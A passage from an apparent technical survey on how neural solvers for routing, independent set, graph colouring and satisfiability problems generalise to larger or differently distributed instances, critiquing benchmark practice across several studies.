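| Random insertion | 9.67% | 13.10% | 13.97% |
| Nearest neighbour | 24.72% | 25.02% | 23.86% |

All three networks still beat both simple rules by a wide margin at a hundred times the training size. Another solver, L2R, narrows the set of candidate cities before choosing, and its gap barely changes, from 4.49% at 1,000 cities to 4.82% at 10,000. Size generalisation therefore seems to be on its way to being solved on uniform maps, but not necessarily on other maps.

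Ba and colleagues call this kind of test too optimistic. One of their objections is that published tables often compare networks trained once and applied to every size with networks trained separately for each size. SIL, for example, has gaps of 1.95% at 1,000 cities and 4.06% at 10,000, better than any network in the table above. Its developers trained a separate network for each size, so these figures measure performance on the training family, not transfer.

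Their other main objection is that uniform maps resemble few real ones, and a generator with adjustable parameters can favour the family a solver trained on. On maps from public benchmark libraries, many of the same solvers did much worse, and some lost to the nearest-neighbour rule. Those maps differ from the training maps in both size and layout, so it isn't possible to tell how much of the loss comes from each, as it is in the tests by Luo and colleagues.

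### How mild the layout shifts are

A solver built on a language model shows why the choice of layouts matters. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as End-to-end Combinatorial Optimization Solvers*, adapted Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with seven billion weights, to seven optimisation problems. The model reads each instance as text, with the coordinates of every city and the distances to its two nearest neighbours, and writes out a route. Jiang and colleagues first trained it on 500,000 solved instances per problem, then briefly used reinforcement learning to reward routes that were short and obeyed the constraints. In testing, the model writes eight answers and keeps the best valid one.

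They tested the model on two new layouts. The clustered one scatters cities around seven random centres, and the mixed one places half the cities that way and the other half uniformly. Besides the TSP and the CVRP, the tests included the orienteering problem, in which a route of limited length must collect as much prize money as possible. Every answer was valid, and the average gaps were:

| Layout | TSP | Orienteering | CVRP |
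|---|---|---|---|
| Training layouts | 1.07% | 1.85% | 4.53% |
| Clustered | 1.41% | 1.89% | 5.12% |
| Mixed | 1.23% | 2.30% | 5.04% |

Jiang and colleagues overstate this result when they write that it proves their models generalise across distributions. The TSP training maps already included uniform maps and two clustered layouts, one with two centres and one with three. Training also covered sizes from 10 to 100 cities, and the routing tests stayed within that range. The model therefore had to handle a new arrangement of clusters, which is a much smaller step than handling clusters without having trained on any.

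The new clusters are also loose. Each has a standard deviation of 0.1 on a map of width 1, so about 86% of its cities fall within 0.2 of its centre. A disc of that radius covers an eighth of the map, so seven that did not overlap would cover nearly 90%. Many of these maps must therefore look like uniform maps with some unevenness. Real maps can have much tighter clusters, large empty regions or cities on a regular grid.

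Having some clusters in its training data probably helped the language model. Its TSP gap rises by about a third on clustered maps, while the gap of the smallest network in the decoder-scaling study, which never trained on clusters, rises sixfold at 100 cities. The two solvers differ in almost every other respect, so this comparison is only suggestive. It also can't show how their absolute quality compares at a fixed size, because the language model was tested on maps of 10 to 100 cities, with eight attempts at each.

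Explosion and implosion maps are mild because each distorts one region and leaves most of the map uniform. The solver therefore makes most of its decisions in surroundings like those it was trained on, which probably explains why Luo and colleagues' results on explosion maps are so close to their results on uniform ones. Good results on these maps are evidence that a solver tolerates local disturbances, but not that it can handle maps that are irregular throughout.

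### What search hides

Many papers report results after a search in which the solver produces many tours or repeatedly repairs one. For someone who only wants a short tour, this is entirely legitimate. But, as with GFACS, it can hide a weak network, and it can even reverse the ranking of two networks. On uniform maps with 1,000 cities, Ba and colleagues measured the following gaps for two solvers, with greedy decoding and after 1,000 rounds of improvement:

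| Solver | Greedy | After search |
|---|---|---|
| LEHD | 3.12% | 0.73% |
| L2C-Insert | 4.76% | 0.49% |

LEHD performs better than L2C-Insert without search but worse with it. The search took 7.5 hours for LEHD and 1.2 hours for L2C-Insert, so the two were not given equal time in the comparison with search.

Search can also make up for a much weaker network. Luo and colleagues tested random reconstruction, in which the solver repeatedly removes part of a tour, rebuilds it, and keeps improvements. A thousand rounds reduced the smallest network's gap from 2.27% to 0.48% on 16 uniform maps of 1,000 cities. The largest network, which has about a hundred times as many weights, reaches 0.58% without search on 128 such maps. A paper that reported only results after search could present either network as a strong generaliser.

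Reconstruction adds computing time, but it also brings the problem closer to the training sizes. Ba and colleagues list LEHD's version among the methods that break a large instance into pieces comparable to those in training. A network trained on 100 cities may be poor at planning a route through 1,000 but good at repairing a stretch of a few dozen. Many such repairs can produce a good tour without the network ever planning a good route through the whole map. The gap after reconstruction is therefore evidence about the complete method, and the greedy gap is better evidence of how well the network itself generalises to larger instances.

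The language model's shift tests share this weakness, since Jiang and colleagues report them only for the best of eight answers. On the layouts used in training, a single answer was valid for 91% of TSP instances and 80% of CVRP instances, with average gaps of 2.32% and 8.27% over the valid ones. With eight answers, every instance had a valid one and the gaps fell to 1.07% and 4.53%. Sampling could hide an increase in invalid routes on the new layouts, because only one of the eight needs to be valid.

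### Whether the training family is the right test

Thyssens, Sentanoe and colleagues (2025), in *On Distributional Dependent Performance of Classical and Neural Routing Solvers*, question whether broad generalisation should be the goal. They argue that because routing problems are NP-hard, nobody should expect one solver to do well on every kind of instance. A network of fixed size also has to trade accuracy on one family against accuracy on others. They therefore propose judging a solver mainly by how well it fits the family it was trained on, and they want that family to have a structure worth learning.

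Standard generators produce little such structure because they draw each city independently, but a delivery company serves many of the same customers repeatedly, in different combinations. To imitate this, Thyssens and colleagues generate one large fixed map with between 200 and 10,000 customers, and create every training and test instance by drawing 100 customers from it. In the CVRP, the depot stays fixed as well. A network can then learn where these customers are.

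The argument is reasonable, and it corrects the field's habit of treating poor transfer to arbitrary families as a failure. A solver's results on other cities' maps are irrelevant to a company whose customers rarely change. The experiments support the proposal less well than the argument does.

Thyssens and colleagues compared networks trained on draws from the fixed map with networks trained on the general layout that had produced the map. They did this for three solvers on four TSP test sets and four CVRP test sets, with ten seconds per instance. Training on the fixed map gave the smaller gap in 13 of 24 comparisons:

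| Layout of the fixed map | Comparisons won by training on the fixed map |
|---|---|
| Rotation | 6 of 6 |
| Explosion | 5 of 6 |
| Uniform | 1 of 6 |
| Clustered or half-clustered | 1 of 6 |

Thyssens and colleagues expected specialised training to help little on uniform maps, which have no structure to learn. But it usually made results worse on clustered maps, which imitate the locations of real customers. NeuOpt's gap on clustered TSP maps, for example, was 2.36% with specialised training and 0.32% without it.

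If a network benefits from seeing the same customers repeatedly, it should benefit more when the fixed map is small. Each customer appears in 1% of instances when the map has 10,000 customers and in half of them when it has 200. Yet in the TSP tests with 0.7 seconds per instance, all four solvers had larger gaps on the small fixed maps than on the large ones for both explosion and rotation layouts. On explosion maps, BQ's gap was 3.12% with 200 customers and 0.15% with 10,000. On clustered maps, POMO and BQ did better with the smaller map, while the other two solvers did worse.

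Some neural solvers beat HGS on half-clustered maps. With 50 seconds per instance, one of them found solutions 4.2% better than HGS's. This is hard to believe, because LKH-3, an independent classical solver, came within 0.3% of HGS on the same instances and would have to be about as far from the best possible solutions. Ba and colleagues found HGS only 0.29% above the best known solutions, on average, on 99 library instances with fewer than 1,000 customers. The gap seems more likely to come from a difference in configuration, or in how the programs read the instances, than from a real 4% improvement on problems with 100 customers.

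Search also complicates these comparisons. Thyssens and colleagues gave every method the same time limit. POMO and BQ build a tour quickly and then stop, so the researchers added simulated annealing, a generic improvement procedure, to use the remaining time. The results therefore compare complete systems and only partly measure what the networks learned about the customers.

### The shifts that deployment brings

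The objection to Thyssens and colleagues is that a deployed solver usually faces instances from outside its training family before long. Even a company with loyal customers gains new ones, moves a depot, or sees seasonal changes in demand. Thyssens and colleagues grant that robustness matters in practice. Ba and colleagues go further, arguing that a single network should perform well zero-shot on varied maps. They attribute solvers' failures to generalise mainly to narrow training data, and suggest that a little more training on the target family could make these solvers practical.

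The two positions lead to different tests because they rest on different assumptions about the user. A company that can retrain its solver whenever its circumstances change should care most about accuracy on its current instance family. If a company wants to keep using a solver without retraining it, it needs to test how the solver handles the changes the company expects, first one at a time and then together.

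Changing the vehicle capacity can hurt a solver more than changing the layout. In the 2025 tests of constraint tightness, raising only the vehicle capacity made POMO's gap about nine times as large. The language model's CVRP gap rose by only about half a percentage point when the layout changed. These are different solvers, so the sizes of the two effects are not directly comparable, but the layout result would not have suggested such a large effect from capacity.

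The newer routing experiments rarely test changes in vehicle capacity. Luo and colleagues cover only the TSP, which has no capacity, and leave the CVRP to future work. Jiang and colleagues change only the layout in their CVRP tests. Thyssens and colleagues use the same fixed customers in training and test instances, so their design cannot test how a solver performs when vehicle capacity increases.

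## Experiments on independent set and other graph problems

A routing solver can correct for some distribution shifts by rescaling the map, but an instance of maximum independent set has no distances to rescale. It consists only of nodes and edges, so the structure of a good solution depends on how many neighbours the nodes have and how unevenly the edges are spread.

### The random graph families

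Most experiments use graphs from four random families. In Erdős–Rényi graphs with edge probability $p$, most nodes have close to the mean degree, and in random regular graphs all nodes have the same degree $d$. The other two families have more structure.

- A preferential-attachment graph, also called a Barabási–Albert graph, grows one node at a time. Each new node connects to $m$ existing nodes, favouring those that already have many neighbours, so a few early nodes become hubs.
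- A small-world graph, also called a Watts–Strogatz graph, starts as a ring in which each node connects to its $k$ nearest nodes. The generator then redirects a small share of the edges to random nodes. Two neighbours of the same node are often neighbours of each other.

These differences matter even when size and density are similar. In *Neural Tractability via Structure*, Li, Chen and Guo (2025) generated graphs of about 750 nodes with mean degrees between 22 and 24. Given ten minutes per graph, Gurobi found independent sets containing about 13% of the nodes in small-world graphs, 19% in Erdős–Rényi graphs and 30% in graphs from a variant of preferential attachment that adds triangles. A network that has learned roughly what share of nodes to select in one family will therefore select the wrong share in the others.

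Many tests of "size generalisation" on Erdős–Rényi graphs also change the mean degree, which grows with the number of nodes when $p$ is fixed. When Li and colleagues kept $p$ at 0.03 and enlarged their graphs from about 750 to 1,100 nodes, the mean degree rose from 22 to 33, and the share of nodes in the independent sets Gurobi found fell from 19% to 14%. In their sparser small-world graphs, where $k$ stayed fixed, that share was 18% at both sizes. In *Solving Max-Cut to Global Optimality via Feasibility-Preserving Graph Neural Networks* (2026), a network trained on 100-node graphs with $p=0.1$ had a relative objective gap of 0.6% at that size, 2.5% at 150 nodes and 4.1% at 200. The mean degree doubled over the same range, so the larger gap could be due to size, degree or both.

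### Whether the network contributes anything

Transfer is worth studying only if the network does something useful. Two critiques from 2022 questioned whether this was true of the networks in prominent independent-set solvers.

One of these solvers, published by Zhuwen Li, Qifeng Chen and Vladlen Koltun in 2018, combines a GNN with a tree search. The GNN produces 32 lists of probabilities that each node belongs to the largest independent set. For each list, the search selects nodes in descending order of probability and excludes their neighbours, until it reaches a node it has already excluded. It stores each partial solution in a queue, and later takes partial solutions from the queue and runs the GNN again on their undecided nodes. The solver also uses two techniques from the classical solver KaMIS: reduction, which shrinks the graph before the search, and local search on the finished solutions.

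Böther, Kißig and colleagues (2022), in *What's Wrong with Deep Learning in Tree Search for Combinatorial Optimization*, rewrote this solver and trained it on graphs made from satisfiability formulas in SATLIB, a public collection. They then replaced the GNN's probabilities with random numbers. With reduction and local search switched on, the average set sizes were:

| Test graphs | Trained network | Random numbers |
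|---|---|---|
| SATLIB (training family) | 426.25 | 426.48 |
| Erdős–Rényi, 700–800 nodes | 43.90 | 44.02 |
| DIMACS challenge graphs | 76.49 | 76.51 |
| Protein-interaction graphs | 1,002.67 | 1,002.79 |

The random version in this table also used two extra rules for managing the queue, so the network is not the only difference between the columns. But Böther and colleagues found that results were very similar with and without the GNN when reduction and local search were on. With both switched off, their version of the solver found an independent set for only 2 of the 500 SATLIB graphs within 30 seconds, even though it had trained on that family. They tried unsuccessfully to contact Li, Chen and Koltun about these findings.

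The same test gave the opposite result for LwD (Learning what to Defer), a solver trained by reinforcement learning that adds several nodes to the set at each step. Replacing its network with random numbers made its solutions noticeably worse. LwD had also trained only on SATLIB, yet it found near-optimal sets in every other collection except one built to be hard. On the DIMACS graphs it took 4 seconds on average, against 121 for KaMIS. The quality of its solutions is good evidence of transfer between families, because the network mattered and LwD used neither reduction nor local search.

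The other critique concerned a "physics-inspired" GNN that Martin Schuetz, Kyle Brubaker and Helmut Katzgraber published in 2022. It trains from scratch on each graph it solves, so it doesn't need to transfer between graphs. Its loss rewards selected nodes and penalises edges between them. They reported that it matched or beat existing solvers and scaled to millions of variables, but for independent set they compared it with only one slow approximation algorithm.

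Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi (2022), in *Modern graph neural networks do worse than classical greedy algorithms*, compared the GNN with a greedy rule that always takes a node with the fewest remaining neighbours. They used random regular graphs of degrees 3 and 5 with up to a million nodes. At degree 5, the greedy rule found independent sets 6% larger than the GNN's, and at a million nodes it was more than 10,000 times faster. They proposed this rule as the minimum any new method should beat. They also argued that these graphs are probably easy and that harder tests should use degrees above 16, where the large independent sets separate into clusters. Their critique prompted Gamarnik's theoretical note on the limits of local algorithms.

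Schuetz, Brubaker and Katzgraber (2023) answered this criticism in *Reply to: Modern graph neural networks do worse than classical greedy algorithms*. They switched to another type of GNN layer and raised the penalty for selecting adjacent nodes from 2 to 10. Their sets then reached about 94.7% of the theoretical upper bound on graphs of degree 3, matching the greedy rule, but remained slightly behind it at degree 5. They also simplified the final check for adjacent selected nodes, and their running time then grew more slowly with graph size than the greedy rule's.

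This only partly answers the critique, because stronger classical methods do much better than the greedy rule. Simulated annealing, which makes random changes and accepts bad ones less often as it runs, reaches 98.4% of the same bound at degree 3.

The reply's argument about benchmarks is stronger. Schuetz and colleagues point out that real networks often have hubs, which random regular graphs lack, and that a greedy rule is not a universal baseline. In *Reply to: Inability of a graph neural network heuristic to outperform greedy algorithms* (Schuetz, Brubaker and Katzgraber, 2023), which answers a similar critique about maximum cut, they add that their method can beat greedy algorithms on hard, dense instances.

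### Solvers trained for the graphs they are tested on

Wu, Zhao and Arora (2025), in *Unrealized Expectations*, ran a broader comparison with newer solvers. They trained each learned solver separately for nearly every combination of size and density, on 4,000 graphs each, and took its best solution out of 20. Most of these tests therefore involve no transfer. The reference was ReduMIS, the stronger of KaMIS's two algorithms, running on a single processor thread. These are the gaps on Erdős–Rényi graphs with 1,000 nodes:

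| Solver | Mean degree 10 | Mean degree 30 | Mean degree 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LwD | 1.5% | 3.3% | 4.1% |
| LTFT | 6.1% | 8.4% | 8.6% |
| DIFUSCO | 3.9% | 12.2% | 16.9% |
| Greedy (fewest neighbours) | 4.1% | 7.8% | 9.0% |

LwD, the oldest learned solver in the comparison, was the best of the three at every density. DIFUSCO beat the greedy rule only on the sparsest graphs, and LTFT beat it only slightly on the densest. On graphs of 800 to 1,200 nodes derived from hard constraint problems, all four learned solvers in the study did worse than the greedy rule. This is evidence against the hope that neural methods do better on dense instances, but Wu and colleagues did not test the physics-inspired GNN.

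LTFT builds its independent set one node at a time. On most of the Erdős–Rényi graphs with mean degree 30 or more, it chose a node with the fewest remaining neighbours in over 85% of its steps. It had largely learned the greedy rule of always choosing such a node, which explains why its results are so similar to the greedy algorithm's. A solver that learns this rule may transfer well to new graphs, but it will have the rule's weaknesses there too.

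The greedy rule's weaknesses can be severe on preferential-attachment graphs. With 1,000 nodes and $m=150$, it found sets of 81.5 nodes on average, while ReduMIS and LwD both found 150. The greedy rule probably does badly because the generator starts from $m$ nodes with no edges between them. These nodes form an independent set of 150, but as the oldest nodes they gain the most neighbours, so the greedy rule avoids them. Schuetz and colleagues were therefore right that beating the greedy rule is not a sufficient test on every family. A strong classical solver such as ReduMIS is a better reference.

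### Measuring the cost of transfer

A gap to the best known solution mixes the cost of transfer with the solver's general weakness. Suppose the best known set has $C$ nodes, a solver trained on the test family finds $A$, and the same kind of solver trained on another family finds $B$. Then

$$\frac{B}{C}=\frac{A}{C}\times\frac{B}{A}.$$

The ratio $A/C$ measures how good the solver is when the training and test families are the same, and $B/A$ measures how much of that quality remains when the family changes. Li and colleagues' base solver, a GFlowNet of the same kind as LTFT, found sets 13.6% smaller on average than Gurobi's on dense small-world graphs, even when trained on that family. If a network trained on another family lost a further 5%, its total gap would be about 18%, and most of that gap would not come from the change of family.

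Few studies report both ratios. Wu and colleagues could not finish training one solver, the diffusion model DiffUCO, on their largest and densest graphs, so they tested networks trained on smaller or sparser ones. Their results allow a comparison between tripling the size and tripling the density. The gaps are relative to ReduMIS:

| Training graphs | Test graphs | DiffUCO | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
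| 1,000 nodes, degree 10 | same | 1.4% | 4.1% |
| 1,000 nodes, degree 10 | 3,000 nodes, degree 10 | 2.0% | 4.9% |
| 1,000 nodes, degree 100 | 3,000 nodes, degree 100 | 3.7% | 8.9% |
| 1,000 nodes, degree 100 | 1,000 nodes, degree 300 | 28.7% | 13.6% |

Tripling the graph size at a constant mean degree hardly hurt DiffUCO, while tripling the degree made it much worse than the greedy rule. Transfer does not account for all of the 28.7% gap, because LTFT and DIFUSCO still had gaps of 12% and 19% when trained directly on graphs of degree 300. These graphs are therefore difficult for learned solvers even without transfer. Each setting also had only eight test graphs. But the difference between the effects of tripling size and tripling degree is too large for either point to explain.

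Wu and colleagues found that DIFUSCO performed significantly worse on larger graphs even when the mean degree stayed the same, but they left those results out of their tables.

Li and colleagues trained a GFlowNet on 100 graphs of one kind, such as small sparse ones. They tested it, with its weights fixed, on small and large, sparse and dense graphs from the same family, and on graphs from other families. For each kind of test graph they also trained a specialised GFlowNet. They reported $100(B/A-1)$, which is zero when the transferred network does as well as the specialised one.

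The drop in performance depended on which family the network had trained on, and a change in density could hurt more than a change in size. But the large graphs had only about 1.5 times as many nodes as the small ones, while in the preferential-attachment family the dense graphs had nearly six times the mean degree of the sparse ones. Li and colleagues ran the within-family tests on small-world graphs and two kinds of preferential-attachment graph, whose mean degree barely changes with size, so their size tests isolate the effect of size better than tests that hold the edge probability $p$ fixed.

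If the specialised network is badly trained, $A$ is too small and the measure understates the loss from transfer. It is therefore best to also report the gap to a strong classical solver.

### Fixing some decisions and solving the rest exactly

Li and colleagues also tested a way to recover part of the lost performance without changing the weights. It uses the fact that many NP-hard problems become easy on graphs that resemble trees. In a tree, for example, one can find a largest independent set by repeatedly taking a node with at most one neighbour and deleting that neighbour, if there is one.

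The method extends this to other graphs by covering the graph with overlapping groups of nodes, called bags, and arranging the bags in a tree. Both ends of every edge must appear together in some bag, and the bags containing any given node must be connected in the tree. An exact algorithm can then work from the leaves to the root, trying every valid selection within each bag and keeping the best result for each possible selection of the nodes it shares with the next bag. The running time doubles with each node added to a bag, so the algorithm is impractical when bags are large. The width is the size of the largest bag minus one, and a graph's treewidth is the smallest width possible for it.

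1. The method finds the smallest set of nodes whose removal leaves at most 11 nodes in every bag. This set is called the modulator.
2. The network solves the whole graph as usual, but the method keeps only its decisions about the modulator.
3. The exact algorithm finds the best way to decide all the other nodes. It has at most $2^{11}=2{,}048$ selections to try per bag.

Keeping some of the network's decisions and solving the rest exactly can never make a solution worse. The exact algorithm returns the best completion of the kept decisions, and the network's own solution is one of those completions. If the kept decisions all belong to one optimal solution, the result is optimal. Otherwise, the exact algorithm cannot undo the wrong decisions, but it still replaces the network's mistakes elsewhere.

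How much exact completion helps depends on the graph. With training and test graphs from the same family, it reduced the average gap on small, sparse small-world graphs from 8.5% to 7.4%. On large, dense Erdős–Rényi graphs the gap only fell from 1.86% to 1.85%, probably because the modulator contains so many nodes that little is left to solve exactly. For maximum cut on sparse random regular graphs, the gap fell from 3.1% to 1.9%. On the small, sparse small-world graphs, the extra computation took about five times as long as the network.

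Exact completion also improved transferred networks, although it did not close every gap to the specialised ones. The comparison slightly favours the transferred networks, since even those that score above zero had help from an exact algorithm that the specialised reference network did not use. A fair test of transfer with exact completion would give it to the specialised network too.

The guarantee applies to each network solution separately. Li and colleagues tried a variant that discards most of the network's selections at random and has the network select again before the exact step. It usually found larger sets, but on the large, dense Erdős–Rényi graphs its best of 20 averaged 73.85 nodes, compared with 74.16 without the variant. The exact algorithm completed each solution optimally, but the network's new selections were worse.

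### Hybrids trained on one family

*Dual-GNN Multilevel Coarsening for Maximum Independent Set* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports broader transfer from a method that also leaves the final choices to a search. Chen and Li trained it only on Erdős–Rényi graphs with $p=0.35$ and 100 or 300 nodes. The method merges nodes into clusters of at most eight, using one GNN to help choose which clusters to merge and another to rank the independent sets inside each cluster. It keeps the best three sets from each cluster, and a search then combines them and adds any other nodes that fit.

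On graphs with 1,000 and 2,000 nodes, the solver found larger independent sets on average than every other method in Chen and Li's study, including ReduMIS. Chen and Li also report that it transferred effectively to graphs of other densities and to preferential-attachment, small-world and block-model graphs. In block-model graphs, the chance of an edge between two nodes depends on which groups they belong to.

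The networks' inputs may help to explain this. Most are ratios, such as a cluster's size or mean degree divided by the number of nodes in the graph. When $p$ is fixed, the ratio of mean degree to graph size stays within the training range, which should help with larger graphs, but it changes when $p$ changes.

The set sizes alone don't show how much of the transfer comes from the networks, because a hand-written score that needs no training also helps choose the clusters, and the search makes the final selection. The margins between methods are also small in absolute terms. On 500-node graphs the largest sets have only about 19 nodes, so one node is about 5% of the set.

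He and Vitercik's vertex-cover network still outperforms the algorithm it imitates when graphs are larger than those it was trained on or of an unfamiliar type. They trained it on 16-node graphs and tested it on graphs of up to 1,024 nodes. They also tested it on Erdős–Rényi, star-shaped, tree-like "lobster" and planar graphs. The best covers contain about 80% of the nodes in their Erdős–Rényi graphs but only 15% in the star-shaped ones, so a network that had only memorised a typical share would fail.

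### When only a perfect solution counts

An independent set can be slightly too small and still be useful, but a graph colouring either works or it doesn't. The task is to give every node one of $q$ colours so that no two neighbours match. Skenderi, Buffoni and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks in Solving Hard Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, a group that includes Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi, tested a recurrent version of the physics-inspired GNN on random graphs with up to 256 nodes, the range used in training. They counted how many graphs each method coloured perfectly, as a share of those that at least one method could colour:

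| Method | 3 colours | 5 colours |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-inspired GNN | 92.5% | 68.7% |
| Simulated annealing | 90.3% | 74.5% |
| Focused local search | 99.96% | 80.7% |

The GNN beat simulated annealing with three colours but did worse than both classical methods with five. When it failed, it left slightly fewer conflicting edges on average than they did, so its failures were often close to valid colourings.

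The colouring network's results got worse on graphs with 1,024 nodes, which Skenderi and colleagues attribute to the graphs being outside the training range. But even a network that transferred perfectly should solve a smaller share of larger graphs. If a solver makes errors at a constant rate per node and colours 90% of 256-node graphs without error, it should colour only about 66% of 1,024-node graphs without error, because they have four times as many nodes and $0.9^4\approx0.66$. A falling success rate is therefore weaker evidence of poor size generalisation than a rising share of conflicting edges would be.

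Classical methods face the same difficulty but coped better with it. Skenderi and colleagues estimated the highest mean degree at which each method still succeeds on typical graphs as the size grows to infinity. With five colours, it was 13.0 for focused local search and at most 11.4 for the GNN. With three colours, it was 4.4 for local search and at most 4.0 for the GNN.

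## Experiments on satisfiability

Researchers train networks on two satisfiability tasks, predicting whether a formula has a satisfying assignment and finding one. Networks can predict satisfiability almost perfectly in families where they often fail to find satisfying assignments, and performance on the two tasks also generalises differently to new families.

### NeuroSAT

Selsam, Lamm and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision*, trained a graph neural network called NeuroSAT to predict whether a formula is satisfiable, and found that it had largely learned to find satisfying assignments too. A literal is a variable or its negation, and NeuroSAT's graph has one node for every literal and one for every clause. An edge joins each clause to each of its literals, and a different kind of edge joins each literal to its negation. The formula $(x_1\lor x_2)\land(\lnot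 x_1\lor x_2)$ therefore has four literal nodes and two clause nodes. The node for $x_2$ is joined to both clause nodes, and the node for $\lnot x_2$ is joined to neither.

In each round the clauses update first and the literals second:

$$c\leftarrow U_C\Big(c,\sum_{\ell\in c}f(\ell)\Big),\qquad \ell\leftarrow U_L\Big(\ell,\,\bar\ell,\sum_{c\ni\ell}g(c)\Big).$$

Here $c$ and $\ell$ are the vectors of a clause and a literal, $\bar\ell$ is the vector of the negated literal, $f$ and $g$ are MLPs, and $U_C$ and $U_L$ are recurrent units, which carry a memory from round to round. After the last round, the network computes one number, a vote, from each literal's vector, and the average vote is the prediction. The weights are the same in every round, so the network can run for any number of rounds.

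The training formulas come in pairs. A generator called SR adds random clauses until a classical solver finds the formula unsatisfiable, then flips one literal in the last clause to make the satisfiable partner. This always works because any assignment that satisfied the earlier clauses must have made every literal in the last clause false, so flipping one of them makes that clause true. The two formulas differ in one literal out of about a thousand, which prevents the network from using crude statistics such as the number of clauses to tell them apart.

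Selsam and colleagues trained NeuroSAT on millions of formulas with 10 to 40 variables. It correctly labelled 85% of new 40-variable formulas, including 96% of the unsatisfiable ones and 73% of the satisfiable ones. When it correctly labels a satisfiable formula, its votes change abruptly from weakly favouring "unsatisfiable" to strongly favouring "satisfiable", and the literals' vectors separate into two clusters. Reading one cluster as true and the other as false gave a satisfying assignment for 70% of the satisfiable formulas. These assignments are better evidence than the labels because anyone can check them against the formulas.

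NeuroSAT also solved more of the larger formulas when it ran for longer. It solved under 10% of satisfiable 200-variable formulas with the 26 rounds used in training and 25% with four times as many.

### Colouring, cliques and other encodings

Any problem in NP can be translated into a satisfiability formula, so Selsam and colleagues could test NeuroSAT, without retraining it, on problems it had never seen. They generated small graphs from six random families and encoded questions about colourings, cliques, vertex covers and dominating sets, which are sets of nodes such that every other node has a neighbour in the set. Of the 7,200 formulas, 4,888 were satisfiable, and NeuroSAT solved 85% of these when run for 512 rounds.

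The network did generalise, since it found valid solutions to formulas with a structure absent from its training. But the graphs had only ten nodes and seventeen edges on average. A program can find a six-node vertex cover by trying all 210 ways to choose six nodes out of ten, and the largest clique and dominating-set questions need at most 252 trials each. The formulas were much longer than the questions they encoded, and had over two and a half times as many clauses as the 40-variable SR formulas.

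The classical method used for comparison was also weak. Selsam and colleagues note that survey propagation, a message-passing method, solved none of the 4,888 formulas. It assumes that the formula's graph looks like a tree around each node, and short loops in small formulas break that assumption. Selsam and colleagues concede that NeuroSAT is far less reliable than the best classical solvers.

### Seven families under one protocol

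*G4SATBench* (Li, Guo and Si, 2023) is the first systematic comparison, covering seven formula families and several GNN designs. Two families are random, namely SR and 3-SAT with about as many clauses as random formulas can have before they become unsatisfiable. Two imitate industrial formulas. In the community family, most clauses contain variables from only one group, and in the popularity-similarity family, a few variables appear very often. The other three encode clique, dominating-set and vertex-cover problems.

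The small ("easy") formulas in the first four families have 10 to 40 variables, and the medium ones 40 to 200. The table shows NeuroSAT's results when training and test formulas come from the same family and size range. Li and colleagues trained separate networks for the two tasks.

| Family | Correct label, easy | Correct label, medium | Solution found, easy | Solution found, medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
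| SR | 96.0% | 78.0% | 79.8% | 37.3% |
| Random 3-SAT | 96.3% | 84.9% | 80.6% | 41.6% |
| Community | 98.8% | 99.6% | 89.3% | 70.8% |
| Popularity-similarity | 96.6% | 96.8% | 88.8% | 71.0% |
| Clique | 97.9% | 89.4% | 63.4% | – |
| Dominating set | 99.8% | 99.7% | 98.9% | 96.2% |
| Vertex cover | 100.0% | 99.8% | 99.7% | 96.0% |

The dash marks a setting in which some training runs failed. Each solution rate is the share of satisfiable formulas solved. CaDiCaL, a classical exact solver, solved all the satisfiable formulas in under 0.05 seconds per formula on average.

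The networks that look for solutions trained without solved examples. Their loss treats each variable $i$ as true with probability $x_i$ and adds up $-\log V_c$ over all clauses, where $V_c$ is the probability that clause $c$ holds:

$$V_c=1-\prod_{i\in c^+}(1-x_i)\prod_{i\in c^-}x_i.$$

The set $c^+$ contains the variables that appear unnegated in the clause, and $c^-$ contains those that appear negated. Networks trained on a classical solver's solutions did much worse in most families, and found solutions for only 0.3% of easy community formulas. Li and colleagues suspect that training a network to copy one solution misleads it when a formula has many. The same difficulty arises with independent-set heatmaps on a ring of four nodes.

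Networks trained on SR, 3-SAT, community or popularity-similarity formulas transferred well to the other families when the task was to find solutions to easy formulas. Networks trained on clique, dominating-set or vertex-cover formulas did not, probably because they relied on patterns specific to those encodings. When the task was to find solutions to medium formulas, transfer was weak whatever the training family. When the task was to predict labels, transfer was poor in most cases even on easy formulas, although networks trained on SR did better than the rest.

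One explanation for the difference between the tasks is that the solution-finding loss scores every clause the same way in every family. Li and colleagues found that the networks behave like greedy local search, a classical method that makes sense on any formula. The networks change many variables at first, reducing the number of violated clauses, and then settle on an assignment that sometimes still violates a few. A network trained to predict satisfiability can instead exploit any statistics that correlate with satisfiability in its training family.

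A third task was to predict which variables belong to an unsatisfiable core, a subset of clauses that cannot all be satisfied together. These variables are useful for guiding exact solvers. The networks seemed to transfer well on this task, except to the community family. But in the other six families most variables belong to the core, so a network that always answers "in the core" would transfer well too. On medium 3-SAT formulas all seven GNN designs scored exactly 99.65%, as one would expect if they had all learned roughly that answer.

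### Structure within a family and between families

In *Structure based SAT dataset for analysing GNN generalisation*, Fu, Tompkins and colleagues (2025) introduced StructureSAT, a dataset for finding out which properties of formulas affect transfer. It covers 11 families and nine structural measures, including treewidth, modularity (how clearly the formula's graph divides into communities) and entropy (how irregular the graph is). For most measures, they split each family at the average, trained one network on the formulas below it and another on those above it, and tested both networks. All the results here concern label prediction.

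The tests within a family change roughly one thing at a time. NeuroSAT networks trained on SR formulas with 10 to 40 variables scored about 95% at that size, 65–74% at 40 to 100 variables, and 54–59% at 100 to 200, where guessing scores 50%. Training on the high-entropy half of the training formulas raised accuracy at 40 to 100 variables from 64.8% to 73.8%, the largest effect of any measure at that size. However, formulas with more variables tend to have higher values on most of the measures, so some of this gain may come from training on larger formulas.

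Backbone size had a stronger effect. The backbone is the set of variables that take the same value in every satisfying assignment, so a large one leaves a solver little freedom. Fu and colleagues trained NeuroSAT on small random 3-SAT formulas and tested it on satisfiable ones from SATLIB. It labelled 97.1% correctly when the backbone had 10 variables, 71.8% when it had 50 and 42.6% when it had 90. All the test formulas had 100 variables and 403 clauses, so neither size nor density can explain the drop. Formulas with large backbones are probably harder for any method that searches for a solution, so part of the drop may reflect difficulty rather than unfamiliarity.

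To test transfer between families, Fu and colleagues trained GIN, a standard GNN design, on subsets of the SR formulas. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy across eight such subsets, and the average modularity of each test family. The SR formulas have a modularity of 0.38.

| Test family | Accuracy | Modularity |
|---|---|---|
| Popularity-similarity | 87–95% | 0.36 |
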